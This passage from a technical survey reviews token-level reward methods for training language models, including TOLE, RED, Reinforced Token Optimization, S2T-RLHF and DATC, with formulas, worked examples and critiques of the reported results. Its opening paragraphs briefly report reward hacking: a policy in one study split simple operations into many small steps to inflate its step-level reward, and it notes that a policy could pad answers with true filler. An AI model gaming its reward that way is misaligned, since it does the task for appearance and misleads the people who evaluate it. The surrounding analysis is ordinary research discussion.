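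Averaging over sentences would also remove the direct reward for length, but it creates another loophole. *ScalePRM* (2025) tested a reward that gave 40% weight to the average score of the reasoning steps and 60% to the verdict on the whole solution. The policy learned to split simple operations into many small, correct steps, which raised the share of correct steps. In a factual answer, a policy could similarly add true filler to offset the penalty for a false sentence.

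However, this incentive does not always make the model write more. In the citation experiment, the model wrote 7,293 sentences in answer to 2,169 questions before reinforcement learning. Training with the summed reward on the last token increased this to 8,139, but training with the same rewards inside the response left it almost unchanged at 7,322. Both methods give the same total reward for the same answer. Perhaps penalties inside the response make it clearer which added sentences were unsupported, but Huang and colleagues did not test this.

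Longer answers are also not necessarily worse. *Cliff* (2026), which rewards mathematical solutions for the steps before their first mistake, derives a condition under which a wrong solution cannot gain by making that correct part longer. Its main experiments satisfy the condition by giving no reward for the correct part of a wrong solution. But the paper also notes that extra length is a problem only when it is padding. The method is meant to reward added steps that make real progress, and only the judge's verdict can distinguish them from padding. In Fine-Grained RLHF, the relevance model has to make this distinction. Wu and colleagues examined 20 of its mistakes, and all of them concerned background information, where useful detail is hardest to tell from padding.

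## TOLE: token-level rewards for text with several required attributes

Wu and colleagues needed crowd workers because no existing program could detect irrelevant sentences or incomplete answers. A trained classifier can judge simpler qualities. For example, it can estimate how likely a restaurant review is to be positive, or to be about Mexican food, after reading any number of its words. *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses such estimates to give every token its own reward. The method, called TOLE for "token-level", trains a model to write text with required attributes, such as a positive sentiment, a given subject and the past tense. Developers need labelled examples of each attribute, but they don't need people to mark errors or compare answers.

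### A reward from each change in the classifier's score

Several earlier methods steer a language model while it writes. They multiply the model's probability for each candidate token by the classifier's probability that the text, with that token added, has attribute $c$. Li and colleagues write the same rule with a denominator that others usually leave out:

$$P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, c) \;\propto\; \frac{P(c\mid y_{\le t})}{P(c\mid y_{<t})}\; P(y_t\mid y_{<t}).$$

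Here $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$, and $y_{\le t}$ includes that token. The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so it doesn't affect which one is best, but dividing by it makes the fraction measure the token's own contribution. If a review is already 95% likely to be positive, a score of 95% after the next word means that word didn't make the review any more likely to be positive.

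TOLE's reward is based on this change, passed through the sigmoid function $\sigma$:

$$r_t = \sigma\big(P(c\mid y_{\le t}) - P(c\mid y_{<t})\big).$$

A token that leaves the score unchanged gets a reward of 0.5. The largest possible rise in the score gives 0.73, and the largest possible fall gives 0.27. The reward uses a difference, whereas the formula above uses a ratio, and the paper doesn't explain why. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore gets the same reward as a rise from 0.8 to 0.9, although the first doubles the probability and the second increases it by an eighth.

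The policy update changes each token's probability using only that token's reward, not the rewards of later tokens. That reward can still reflect how the text is likely to continue. If the classifier's score on an unfinished text were an accurate forecast of the finished text's score, the change in score would equal PPO's surprise $\delta_t$ for a single reward at the end, without discounting. TOLE therefore uses the classifier as a value model, although the classifier learned from human-written text, not from this policy's own continuations.

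### Noise and the training loop

A policy trained on exact classifier scores may learn the classifier's quirks and repeat the few phrasings it scores highest. Li and colleagues try to prevent this by blurring the rewards, in a procedure they call "First quantize, then noise". One round of training has three steps:

1. The policy continues a set of prompts, the classifier scores the text after every token, and the tokens go into a data pool with their rewards. Each entry stays in the pool for a fixed number of rounds.
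2. The algorithm divides the rewards in the pool into $q$ intervals at their quantiles, so that each interval holds about the same number, and replaces each reward with a random value from its interval. This scrambles the order within an interval but keeps the order between intervals. (The printed formula doesn't quite guarantee this, since its noise can be negative.)
3. The policy update favours tokens with high rewards. It includes a KL penalty and a bonus for entropy, which encourages varied output.

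In tests on sentiment, removing both the intervals and the noise lowered accuracy and diversity. With noise but no intervals, the results depended heavily on how strong the noise was. Using 3, 5, 7 or 9 intervals led to similar final performance, though 5 and 7 reached it somewhat faster.

Training keeps the language model frozen and changes only a small network that produces prompt vectors. Li and colleagues report that this network has 0.003% as many parameters as the language model.

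### The weigher

When a text must have several attributes, each token gets one reward from each attribute's classifier. Li and colleagues reject a simple average of these rewards because the classifiers can contradict each other and different parts of a text serve different attributes. In "The tacos were superb", for example, "tacos" determines the topic and "superb" determines the sentiment.

TOLE trains a small network, the weigher, to set the objective weights at every token. Its input is the language model's last-layer hidden state $h_t$, a list of numbers that represents the text through token $t$. The weigher has two linear layers with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A softmax output layer produces one positive weight per classifier, and the weights sum to 1. The token's combined reward is the weighted sum $\sum_k W_k(h_t)\, r_t^k$.

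The weigher learns from a corpus $\mathcal{Y}$ of texts that have all the required attributes. Its training maximises the average combined reward over these texts, with every token position equally likely:

$$\max_\phi \;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{Y}}\;\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{n} W_{\phi,k}(h_t)\, r_t^k\right],$$

where $\phi$ stands for the weigher's parameters. Nobody has to label which words belong to which attribute.

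A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so the objective is highest when the weigher puts all the weight on the classifier with the highest expected reward. The paper's appendix mentions a "regression layer" in place of the softmax. Because all the rewards are positive, the objective would have no maximum if that layer put no limit on the weights, so the softmax description makes more sense.

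The weigher also learns little about mistakes from this objective, because the corpus contains good examples. In these, the highest reward usually comes from the classifier for the attribute that a word serves. When the policy writes a word that harms an attribute, the highest reward comes from some other classifier.

### Two attributes and four tokens

Suppose the required attributes are positive sentiment and Mexican food, and the policy generates "The tacos were superb". Before the first word, the classifiers assign probabilities of 0.50 to positive and 0.30 to Mexican. The numbers are invented, but the rewards follow TOLE's formula.

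| Token | P(positive) | P(Mexican) | Sentiment reward | Subject reward | Fixed weights (0.5, 0.5) | Weights by token | Reward with these weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.500 |
| tacos | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.475 | 0.646 | 0.560 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.629 |
| were | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.500 |
| superb | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.634 | 0.475 | 0.555 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.618 |

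With fixed weights, the rewards for "tacos" and "superb" are only slightly above the neutral 0.5, because averaging the two classifiers weakens each one's signal. Weights that change by token put them about twice as far above 0.5. A higher learning rate could make up for this difference, but it couldn't help with a token that raised one probability by 0.3 and lowered the other by 0.3. Fixed equal weights would give that token exactly 0.5, the same reward as a token that changed neither probability.

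Now suppose the last word is "bland", which cuts the probability of a positive review from 0.40 to 0.05 and leaves the subject unchanged. The sentiment reward is 0.413 and the subject reward is 0.500, so their average is 0.457. If the weigher gives sentiment a weight of 0.9 because "bland" is a sentiment word, the reward drops to 0.422, a stronger penalty. If it gives the subject a weight of 0.9 because its objective trained it to put more weight on the higher reward, the reward is 0.491 and the penalty almost disappears.

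### Results with one attribute

For sentiment, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to continue positive, negative and neutral prompts with a chosen sentiment. They judged the results with a different classifier from the one that supplied the rewards. The baselines included FUDGE, which steers the model as it generates text, and two reinforcement-learning methods that use one reward per response, PPO and Quark. They measured diversity as the share of distinct three-word sequences.

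| Method | Negative prompt, positive target | Neutral prompt, positive target | Positive prompt, negative target | Neutral prompt, negative target | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 56.04% | 96.92% | 66.84% | 98.76% | 265.79 | 0.83 |
| PPO | 43.13% | 94.10% | 68.12% | 94.95% | 18.34 | 0.71 |
| Quark | 47.32% | 95.50% | 70.50% | 96.65% | 16.92 | 0.75 |
| TOLE | 69.36% | 97.16% | 72.81% | 98.02% | 17.05 | 0.75 |

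TOLE beat Quark by 22 points at turning negative prompts positive, but by only about two points or less in the other three columns. Five students who rated the texts from 0 to 10 also saw a small difference in sentiment, giving TOLE 8.2 and Quark 8.0.

In a detoxification test, each model generated 25 continuations per prompt. The toxicity score of the most toxic continuation averaged 0.527 for the original model, 0.288 after PPO, 0.237 after Quark and 0.206 after TOLE. TOLE's text also had the lowest perplexity of the three trained models. TOLE still performed best on creative-writing prompts from a different dataset.

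PPO and Quark differ from TOLE in more than reward granularity; for instance, they updated the whole language model. Li and colleagues made a closer comparison by training a version of TOLE with one reward per response and the same intervals and noise. This version learned much more slowly on the sentiment task, but they show this only as a curve, without a final score. The evidence that token-level rewards speed up learning is therefore stronger than the evidence that they produce a better final model.

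### Results with two and three attributes

The tests with several attributes used restaurant reviews from Yelp. The required attributes were sentiment and subject (American, Mexican or Asian food), plus tense in the harder version. GPT-2 couldn't produce text on the required subject at first, so Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on labelled reviews before reinforcement learning. Of the baselines below, GeDi steers each token with a second language model, Distributional Lens searches a learned space for the overlap between attributes, and Tailor and Prompt-gating combine prompts for single attributes.

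| Method | Two attributes: sentiment | Two: subject | Two: perplexity | Three attributes: sentiment | Three: subject | Three: tense | Three: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 99.47% | 51.36% | 616.92 | – | – | – | – |
| Distributional Lens | 77.47% | 66.98% | 52.59 | 65.31% | 55.84% | 54.25% | 63.13 |
| Tailor | 80.68% | 68.72% | 40.29 | 68.08% | 58.67% | 33.38% | 42.89 |
| Prompt-gating | 84.80% | 75.02% | 21.77 | 76.93% | 62.73% | 62.24% | 21.87 |
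| TOLE, averaged rewards | 93.68% | 78.72% | 39.13 | 85.10% | 84.72% | 70.82% | 39.08 |
| TOLE with weigher | 91.27% | 86.32% | 38.62 | 86.31% | 92.68% | 89.50% | 40.75 |

TOLE was the most accurate method overall, and its text was more diverse than that of every baseline except GeDi. Prompt-gating's text was clearly more fluent than TOLE's. One of TOLE's sample reviews of a Mexican restaurant includes "you 'll realize your face tremb for making a burrito place", which uses words that suit the topic but makes little sense. The student raters gave TOLE 8.0 for accuracy and Distributional Lens, the next best, 7.5, but they did not rate Prompt-gating.

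The weigher's contribution is smaller than the paper suggests. For the two-attribute version without a weigher, the paper reports an average accuracy of 74.70%, which is also Tailor's figure and looks like a copying error. The two attribute accuracies, 93.68% and 78.72%, average 86.20%, so the weigher added 2.6 points rather than 14. Without it, sentiment was 2.4 points better and subject was 7.6 points worse. With three attributes, the weigher improved all of them, and tense by almost 19 points. But the reported 89.50% for tense matches the average of TOLE's other two scores to two decimal places, which may be a coincidence or another error.

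Li and colleagues compared the weigher only with equal weights. A higher fixed weight on subject might have shifted the balance in the same way, so the ablation doesn't show that weights need to change from token to token. They also say they trained PPO and Quark on the sum of the attribute rewards, but they give no results for either, so the paper doesn't compare token-level with response-level rewards for several attributes.

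The accuracies are also separate for each attribute, although a user who asks for a positive review of a Mexican restaurant needs both attributes in one text. From the two-attribute figures, the share of TOLE's texts that had both could be anywhere from 77.6% to 86.3%. The share with both can be much lower than either separate figure. In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, De Langis, Koo and Kang (2024) trained Llama-2-7B to write text that was both negative and informal. With one form of reward, 45.9% of the texts were negative and 66.1% were informal, but only 19.0% were both.

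### Can the classifier judge unfinished text?

A classifier trained on complete reviews has not been trained to score fragments such as "The food was". Training it on reviews cut off at every possible point, each labelled with the attribute of the whole review, would be more principled. Li and colleagues tried this for sentiment, and accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. They report no significant gain for detoxification either, but give no figures. They measured only the trained policy's performance and did not check whether scores on unfinished text predicted scores on finished text.

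Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on complete texts can give unfinished texts any score, because the loss never involves them. In an extreme case, every unfinished text scores zero and only the last token changes the score. A method like TOLE would then have no useful signal for any earlier token.

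Trained networks needn't behave that badly, but Rashid and colleagues found that reward models trained only on complete texts did worse on one of two tasks. They used reward models to steer a frozen GPT-2 large as it summarised Reddit posts, always taking the highest-scoring token. A separate reward model gave the summaries an average reward of 2.06 when the steering model was trained on unfinished texts and 1.57 when it was trained only on complete texts. On a dialogue task with Llama-2-7B, the two kinds of reward model did equally well. Training only on complete texts may matter less for sentiment, because single words carry so much of it, whereas the quality of a summary depends on the whole text.

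It isn't obvious how to score an unfinished text. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes giving it the score of its best possible completion, so a gloomy opening isn't penalized as long as an excellent text can still follow.

### Control over the weights, and later methods

TOLE's users choose the attributes but not how much each one counts. The weigher derives its weights from the corpus and the classifiers, and Li and colleagues do not test any way of adjusting them. Doubling the sentiment rewards before training the weigher could backfire. In the taco example, sentiment would then have the higher reward on all four tokens, so the best weigher would give the subject no weight. Multiplying the weigher's output by a user's weights seems more promising but would also need testing. Wu and colleagues' fixed weights were crude, but developers could change them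 directly.

De Langis and colleagues also vary the weights, but set them once per response. They use PPO with one score per style, and set each style's weight from the size of its classifier's loss gradient. When the target was negative and informal text, 60.3% of responses had both styles, compared with 56.8% for the best fixed-weight version. *SAW* (2026) changes the weights during training, giving less weight to rewards that have almost stopped varying within a batch. Neither method lets the user choose the trade-off between rewards.

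TOLE's experiments used a 2019 model that was already small by 2024 standards. The researchers have published code for the sentiment experiments on the project's code page, *Source code of "Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation"*. They promise the two-attribute code "as soon as possible", so others can't use the page to check the weigher.

Some later work on required attributes has returned to steering the model as it writes. *C3TG* (2025) adjusts token probabilities using classifiers selected from a set of 17, then revises the text repeatedly to resolve conflicts between attributes. Other researchers have kept token-level rewards in training and applied them to larger models. *RED* (2024) tested them on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, including on a task with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

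Two methods from October 2026 don't score unfinished text. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) uses a reward model's gradients to decide how much of the response's advantage each token gets. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the information each reward's verifier checks to determine how relevant each token is to that reward, without a learned model to set the weights. They say that existing methods for several rewards set weights only for whole responses, but this overlooks TOLE.

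## Deriving token rewards from one score per response

TOLE needs a classifier for each required attribute, which works for sentiment or tense but not for a quality as broad as helpfulness. For such qualities, developers usually have only people's choices between complete responses, and these don't show which words mattered.

Several methods still obtain a signal for every token from such comparisons, without further annotation. RED tracks how a reward model's score changes as the response grows. Reinforced Token Optimization takes token rewards from a second language model trained on the same comparisons. S2T-RLHF divides the score among sentences and then among tokens. Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment uses the reward model's gradients.

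### RED: the change in score after each token

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number. They read that number after the last token, but the network computes an internal state at every token, and the same output layer can turn each state into a score for the text so far. *RED* uses these scores. The reward for token $t$ is the score after it minus the score before it:

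$$\tilde r_t = R_\phi(x, y_{\le t}) - R_\phi(x, y_{\le t-1}).$$

This requires no new training and hardly any extra computation. Suppose a user asks whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the model answers "Well yes maybe". The scores below are invented.

| Text so far | Score | Reward for the newest token |
|---|---|---|
| prompt only | 0 | – |
| Well | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| Well yes | 0.60 | +0.55 |
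| Well yes maybe | 0.40 | −0.20 |

The rewards add up to the final score because every score in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$(0.05 - 0) + (0.60 - 0.05) + (0.40 - 0.60) = 0.40 - 0 .$$

For a response of any length, the token rewards sum to $R_\phi(x,y) - R_\phi(x,\varnothing)$, the full score minus the score of the prompt alone. If the prompt alone scored 0.10, "Well" would get −0.05 and the total would be 0.30. Every response to that prompt loses the same 0.10, so their ranking stays the same. TOLE's rewards don't add up this way because TOLE passes each difference through a sigmoid.

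The token rewards have the correct sum whatever the intermediate scores are, so checking the sum can't detect bad scores. Rashid and colleagues proved that training a reward model on complete responses doesn't constrain its scores for unfinished ones. RED still relies on an ordinary reward model to score unfinished responses sensibly.

### Potential-based shaping

To argue that these rewards leave the best policy unchanged, *RED* draws on a theorem that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999. Choose any function $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. The theorem allows a developer to add the following term to the reward at every step:

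$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Over a response of $T$ tokens, the discounted extra terms add up to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$, where $s_1$ is the prompt and $s_{T+1}$ is the finished response. If finished responses have a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_1)$ remains. This term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it doesn't change which response is best. The same argument holds with a KL penalty.

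RED fits the theorem when $\Phi$ is the reward model's score for unfinished text and zero for finished text. With $\gamma = 1$, adding $F_t$ to a single reward at the end produces exactly RED's differences. In the example, "maybe" gets the final reward of 0.40 minus the potential of 0.60, which is −0.20.

The theorem applies only if the potential depends solely on the text so far, which excludes rewards that use later text to judge an earlier word. The discount in $F_t$ must be the one the algorithm uses, and RED's plain differences meet this condition only at $\gamma = 1$. All finished responses must have the same potential, because any difference would act as a second reward. The original reward must also stay in place. Even then, the theorem covers only the best policy, and the added reward can still change the result of a training run that stops before reaching it.

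Shaping affects learning speed through its effect on the value model. With an untrained value model that predicts zero everywhere, a single reward at the end gives the three tokens surprises of 0, 0 and 0.40, while RED gives 0.05, 0.55 and −0.20. With shaping, the value model learns to predict $V - \Phi$ instead of $V$. Once both value models are exact, the surprises are identical with and without shaping. The potential therefore serves as an initial estimate of the value, and a poor estimate can slow learning.

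### RED's results

The main experiment used three models and Nectar, a dataset of ranked answers to questions, to compare PPO with one reward at the end of each response against PPO with RED's rewards. GPT-4 also compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before reinforcement learning. The last two columns give the trained model's wins minus its losses, in percentage points.

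| Model | Reward score, PPO | Reward score, RED | GPT-4 margin, PPO | GPT-4 margin, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.46 | 3.48 | +2.0 | +39.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 3.97 | 5.63 | +12.5 | +13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.16 | 4.50 | +6.5 | +5.0 |

RED raised the reward score for all three models, but GPT-4's comparisons showed a clear improvement only for the oldest, LLaMA. For the other two, RED won more comparisons but also lost more. On a second task, summarising Reddit posts, the reward score rose by 0.004 for LLaMA, 0.10 for LLaMA3 and 1.05 for Qwen2.5.

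How a method divides the score affects the results. ABC, an earlier method that divides it according to the reward model's attention weights, did worse than ordinary PPO on Nectar. But RED worked even when its token rewards were quite inaccurate. The researchers added random noise to each token's reward, as large as the typical variation within the response, and adjusted the last reward to keep the total unchanged. RED still did better than a single reward at the end of the response.

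### Reinforced Token Optimization: rewards from a DPO model

*DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) takes its token rewards from a language model trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO trains a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss, but with $\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ in place of the reward. This quantity is positive when the trained model gives the response a higher probability than the reference model does. Since the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the log ratio is exactly a sum of one term per token. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.10, the token's log ratio is +1.10 when the DPO model gives it 0.30 and −0.69 when the DPO model gives it 0.05.

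Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO) works as follows:

1. DPO trains a copy of the fine-tuned model on the preference pairs. This copy then stays fixed.
2. The policy, which also starts from the fine-tuned model, writes responses to the prompts.
3. Every token gets its DPO log ratio and its KL penalty as a reward, and the last token also gets the score of a small reward model:

$$r_t = \beta_1 \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} - \beta_2 \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + \mathbb{1}(t=T)\,\beta_3 R_\phi(x,y).$$

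4. PPO updates the policy, which then writes the next batch.

The three coefficients are weights on the objectives. Zhong and colleagues set $\beta_3$ to 1 and recommend a small $\beta_1$ so that the DPO reward doesn't dominate. They include the reward model's score because it helps prevent extremely long or short responses.

Their justification for the log ratios comes from the theory of KL-regularised training. If $r$ is the true reward for each token, the best policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

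$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most that a policy can still expect to earn from state $s$, after KL penalties. The right-hand side is potential-based shaping with $V^*$ as the potential. A token's log ratio thus combines its own reward with the change in what the rest of the response can achieve.

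However, the DPO model only approximates $\pi^*$, and comparisons of whole responses can't identify a single correct way to divide the reward among tokens. Subtracting 0.4 from one token's reward and adding 0.4 to the reward of every token that could come next leaves each response's total unchanged, so both divisions fit the data equally well.

### Was it the reward or its timing?

Zhong and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers. The figures below are adjusted for the judge's preference for long or elaborately formatted answers.

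| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 13.22% | 9.2% |
| DPO | 17.40% | 13.2% |
| SimPO, a later relative of DPO | 25.46% | 14.5% |
| PPO, one reward at the end | 19.47% | 16.2% |
| RTO | 27.00% | 20.3% |
| RTO's rewards, each sentence's sum at its end | 23.77% | 19.0% |
| RTO's rewards, all on the last token | 21.09% | 13.1% |
| RTO's rewards, DPO total subtracted at the end | 27.52% | 19.2% |

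RTO beat PPO by 7.5 and 4.1 points on two benchmarks, but PPO used a reward model with 8 billion parameters, while RTO combined a DPO model with a reward model with 1 billion parameters. The run that put all of RTO's rewards on the last token is a better comparison because it has the same total reward. Giving each token its own reward instead added 5.9 points on one benchmark and 7.2 on the other.

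The last row tests shaping alone. RTO changes the objective because the DPO terms add a second reward to the total. Subtracting their sum from the last token's reward removes this addition and gives finished responses a potential of zero, as the theorem requires. Performance hardly changed, rising by half a point on AlpacaEval 2 and falling by about one on Arena-Hard, so the DPO model seems to have helped mainly by providing information earlier.

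### The sample-complexity proposition

Zhong and colleagues also prove a proposition about how many responses a learner must try before it finds the best one. Let $A$ be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $H$ the length of a response, so there are $A^H$ possible responses. A strong language model $\pi^*$, such as GPT-4, defines the rewards. The response-level reward is $\log \pi^*(y\mid x)$, and each token-level reward is the logarithm of that token's probability given the text before it. The number $\xi$ describes how probable the best response is: the proposition assumes that at least one response has a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$. The number of responses the learner has to try is then

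$$A^H \;\text{ with response-level rewards, and }\; A^{\min(\xi+1,\,H)} \;\text{ with token-level rewards.}$$

Token rewards help because a text's probability can only fall as the text gets longer. Once the probability drops below $A^{-\xi}$, no continuation can be the best response, so the learner can discard every response that begins with that text. With only a single score per response, the learner can't tell where a response went wrong and has to try every response.

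With $A = 2$, $H = 3$ and $\xi = 1$, the numbers are 8 and 4, and the threshold is 1/2. Suppose the learner's first response opens with a token of probability 1/8. That rules out four of the eight responses. The second response opens correctly but reaches a probability of 1/8 at its second token, which rules out two more. The remaining two responses have probabilities of 1/4 and 1/2, so the learner finds the best one by its fourth attempt.

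For longer responses, the stated bound is too low. According to the proof, a response can first fall below the threshold at no more than $A^{\xi+1}$ places, but every position along the best response can add more such places. Suppose $A = 2$, $\xi = 1$ and $H = 10$, with a probability of 1/2 for the best response and 1/20 for a first wrong token at each of the ten positions. An unlucky learner goes wrong ten times before reaching the best response, but the formula gives a maximum of four attempts. Multiplying the bound by $H$ corrects it, and for long responses the result is still far below $A^H$.

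The proposition's assumptions are also remote from real training:

- It assumes exact token rewards, whereas a DPO model supplies noisy estimates.
- The learner can discard an opening only because log probabilities are never positive. With ordinary rewards, a bad token can precede a large gain.
- The learner can't generalise from one response to a similar one. A real policy can, and it starts from a fine-tuned model that already writes reasonable answers.

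For realistic numbers, the bound is too large to be a useful guide to practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a best response of 300 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, $\xi$ is about 9.3. The learner would need about $10^{51}$ attempts with token rewards and $10^{1500}$ without them. The experiments are better evidence of efficiency, with RTO matching PPO's final performance on about an eighth of the data.

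### S2T-RLHF: sentences first, then tokens

RTO and RED treat a response as a single sequence of tokens. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) objects that people judge a response by its claims, instructions and tone, which usually take at least a sentence to express. A reward model's score is already a noisy estimate of these judgements, and dividing it directly among tokens can amplify the noise.

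Chen and colleagues also want the reward divided fairly among sentences but unequally among the tokens within a sentence. Sentences play complementary roles, so a method that gives nearly all the reward to one of them may suppress others that the answer needs. Long sentences already have more influence on training because they contain more tokens. Within a sentence, a name, a number or a "not" can change the meaning, while most function words hardly matter.

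The sentence stage estimates how sensitive the score is to each sentence:

1. For each sentence, the method makes up to three variants by deleting one word, preferably a noun, verb, adjective or adverb, and scores the whole response again.
2. It compares the changes in the score with the changes in the sentence's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A regression summarises the relation in an influence vector $v_i$.
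3. It divides the score by a rule based on Nash bargaining, a theory of how several parties can share a fixed gain. Each sentence gets a positive coefficient $\beta_i$ and a utility $u_i = \sum_j \langle v_i, v_j\rangle \beta_j$. The algorithm adjusts the coefficients until $u_i\beta_i = 1$ for every sentence.
4. Sentence $i$ receives the share $u_i / \sum_j u_j$ of the score.

Suppose two sentences have influence vectors at right angles, with lengths 3 and 1. Then $u_1 = 9\beta_1$, and the condition $u_1\beta_1 = 1$ gives $\beta_1 = 1/3$ and $u_1 = 3$. Similarly, $u_2 = 1$, so the sentences get 75% and 25% of the score. With equal coefficients, the utilities would be 9 and 1, and the split would be 90% to 10%. The bargaining rule therefore still gives the more influential sentence a larger share, but by a smaller margin.

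For the token stage, a small network maps each token's representation to a positive number. Dividing that number by the sentence's total gives the token's share. The network trains along with the policy, without token labels. Taken literally, the printed training objective would lead the network, in good responses, to give larger shares to tokens to which the policy already assigns high probability. These are often the function words that Chen and colleagues want to play down.

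In the PPO update, the shares don't become separate rewards. If $w_t$ is a token's share of the whole response and $\bar w$ the average share, its advantage is

$$A_t = A\left[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{w_t}{\bar w}\right)\right],$$

where $A$ is the advantage of the whole response, $\lambda$ (unrelated to PPO's $\lambda$) sets how much the shares matter, and clipping limits extreme values. If both sentences in the example have ten tokens and each divides its share evenly, the ratios are 1.5 and 0.5. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the tokens get $1.25A$ and $0.75A$.

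Because the shares are never negative, every token in a response moves in the same direction. RED could penalise "maybe" in a good answer, but S2T-RLHF can only reinforce it less. The method may not even do that, since the length of an influence vector doesn't show whether the sentence raised or lowered the score. A false sentence that strongly lowers the score of a good response could therefore receive the largest share of the reinforcement.

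### What S2T-RLHF gained

Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B with PPO on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. S2T-RLHF won about 53% of comparisons against PPO with one reward per response and lost 36.5%. Against ABC, it won 51.5% and lost 38.0%. Against SCAR, which splits up the score using a rule from game theory called the Shapley value, it won about 48% and lost 43.1%. The remaining comparisons were ties.

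The S2T-RLHF ablation suggests that the token stage contributed more to final quality than the sentence stage, so it doesn't clearly favour sentences as the better unit. The full method beat its sentence-only version by 54.5% to 35.4%, but beat its token-only version by only about seven points.

The argument for sentence-level rewards is that they make training more stable. Over the first 1,000 steps, the training objective changed between checkpoints by an average of 0.0113 with one reward per response, 0.0062 with token rewards only, 0.0013 with sentence rewards only and 0.0010 with both. But each method was run only three times, and the reported spreads, from 0.013 to 0.034, are larger than any of the differences between these averages. Between steps 5,000 and 6,000, the averages were much closer, at 0.0072 for S2T-RLHF and 0.0111 for ordinary PPO.

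Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't correct a reward model's mistakes and that scoring the variants takes extra computation. They also consider it less suitable for mathematical proofs and code, where correctness depends on links between steps.

### Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment: using the reward model's gradients

Deleting a word shows how that one edit changes the score. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* estimates the effect of every possible replacement at once. Its method, DATC, works with GRPO, which otherwise gives every token in a response the same advantage $A$.

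1. GRPO computes the advantage of each response as usual.
2. One backward pass through the frozen reward model finds how the score would react to a small change in each token's embedding.
3. For every token $b$ in the vocabulary, the method uses this gradient to estimate $C_t(b)$, the amount by which $b$ would raise the score compared with the policy's average choice at position $t$.
4. It combines these estimates into a credit $d_t$ for the token $a_t$ that the policy actually chose:

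$$d_t = \frac{p_t(a_t)\,C_t(a_t) - m_t}{\sigma}, \qquad m_t = \sum_b p_t(b)^2\, C_t(b),$$

where $p_t$ is the policy's probability, $\sigma$ is the scale that GRPO uses to normalise rewards, and $m_t$ is the same whichever token the policy chose. The credit predicts how the score would react if the policy made $a_t$ more probable.

5. Each token's advantage becomes $A\,w_t$, with $w_t = T\,\mathrm{softmax}_t(A d_t/\tau)$. The weights average 1, and the temperature $\tau$ keeps them between 0.25 and 4 in the main experiments.

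Suppose a position has only two candidates, "accurate" with probability 0.6 and $C = 0.2$, and "vague" with probability 0.4 and $C = -0.3$. With $\sigma = 1$, the credit is +0.096 if the policy sampled "accurate" and −0.144 if it sampled "vague". "Accurate" therefore gets more of the reinforcement in a good response, while "vague" gets more of the suppression in a bad one because $A$ is negative. If three tokens of a response have values of 1, 0 and −1 for $A d_t/\tau$, their weights are 2.00, 0.73 and 0.27.

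As in S2T-RLHF, DATC moves all tokens in the same direction, and the shaping theorem doesn't apply because DATC reweights the advantage instead of adding a reward. DATC has its own guarantee that the new weights increase the predicted reward at least as much as equal weights do, but only in a simplified model where the score changes linearly and each position updates independently. Replacing a word changes the embedding a lot, so the linear estimate may be poor. DATC also requires the policy and the reward model to use matching tokens.

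The researchers trained models from two families on UltraFeedback prompts. Each family had two starting points, a lightly fine-tuned base model and the official instruction-tuned model. The table shows win rates, with the standard deviation over three runs for DATC.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval, GRPO | AlpacaEval, DATC | Arena-Hard, GRPO | Arena-Hard, DATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 37.39% | 49.57 ± 1.12% | 28.49% | 39.31 ± 1.79% |
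| Qwen3-14B, instruct | 72.80% | 73.66 ± 1.59% | 73.60% | 74.86 ± 1.43% |
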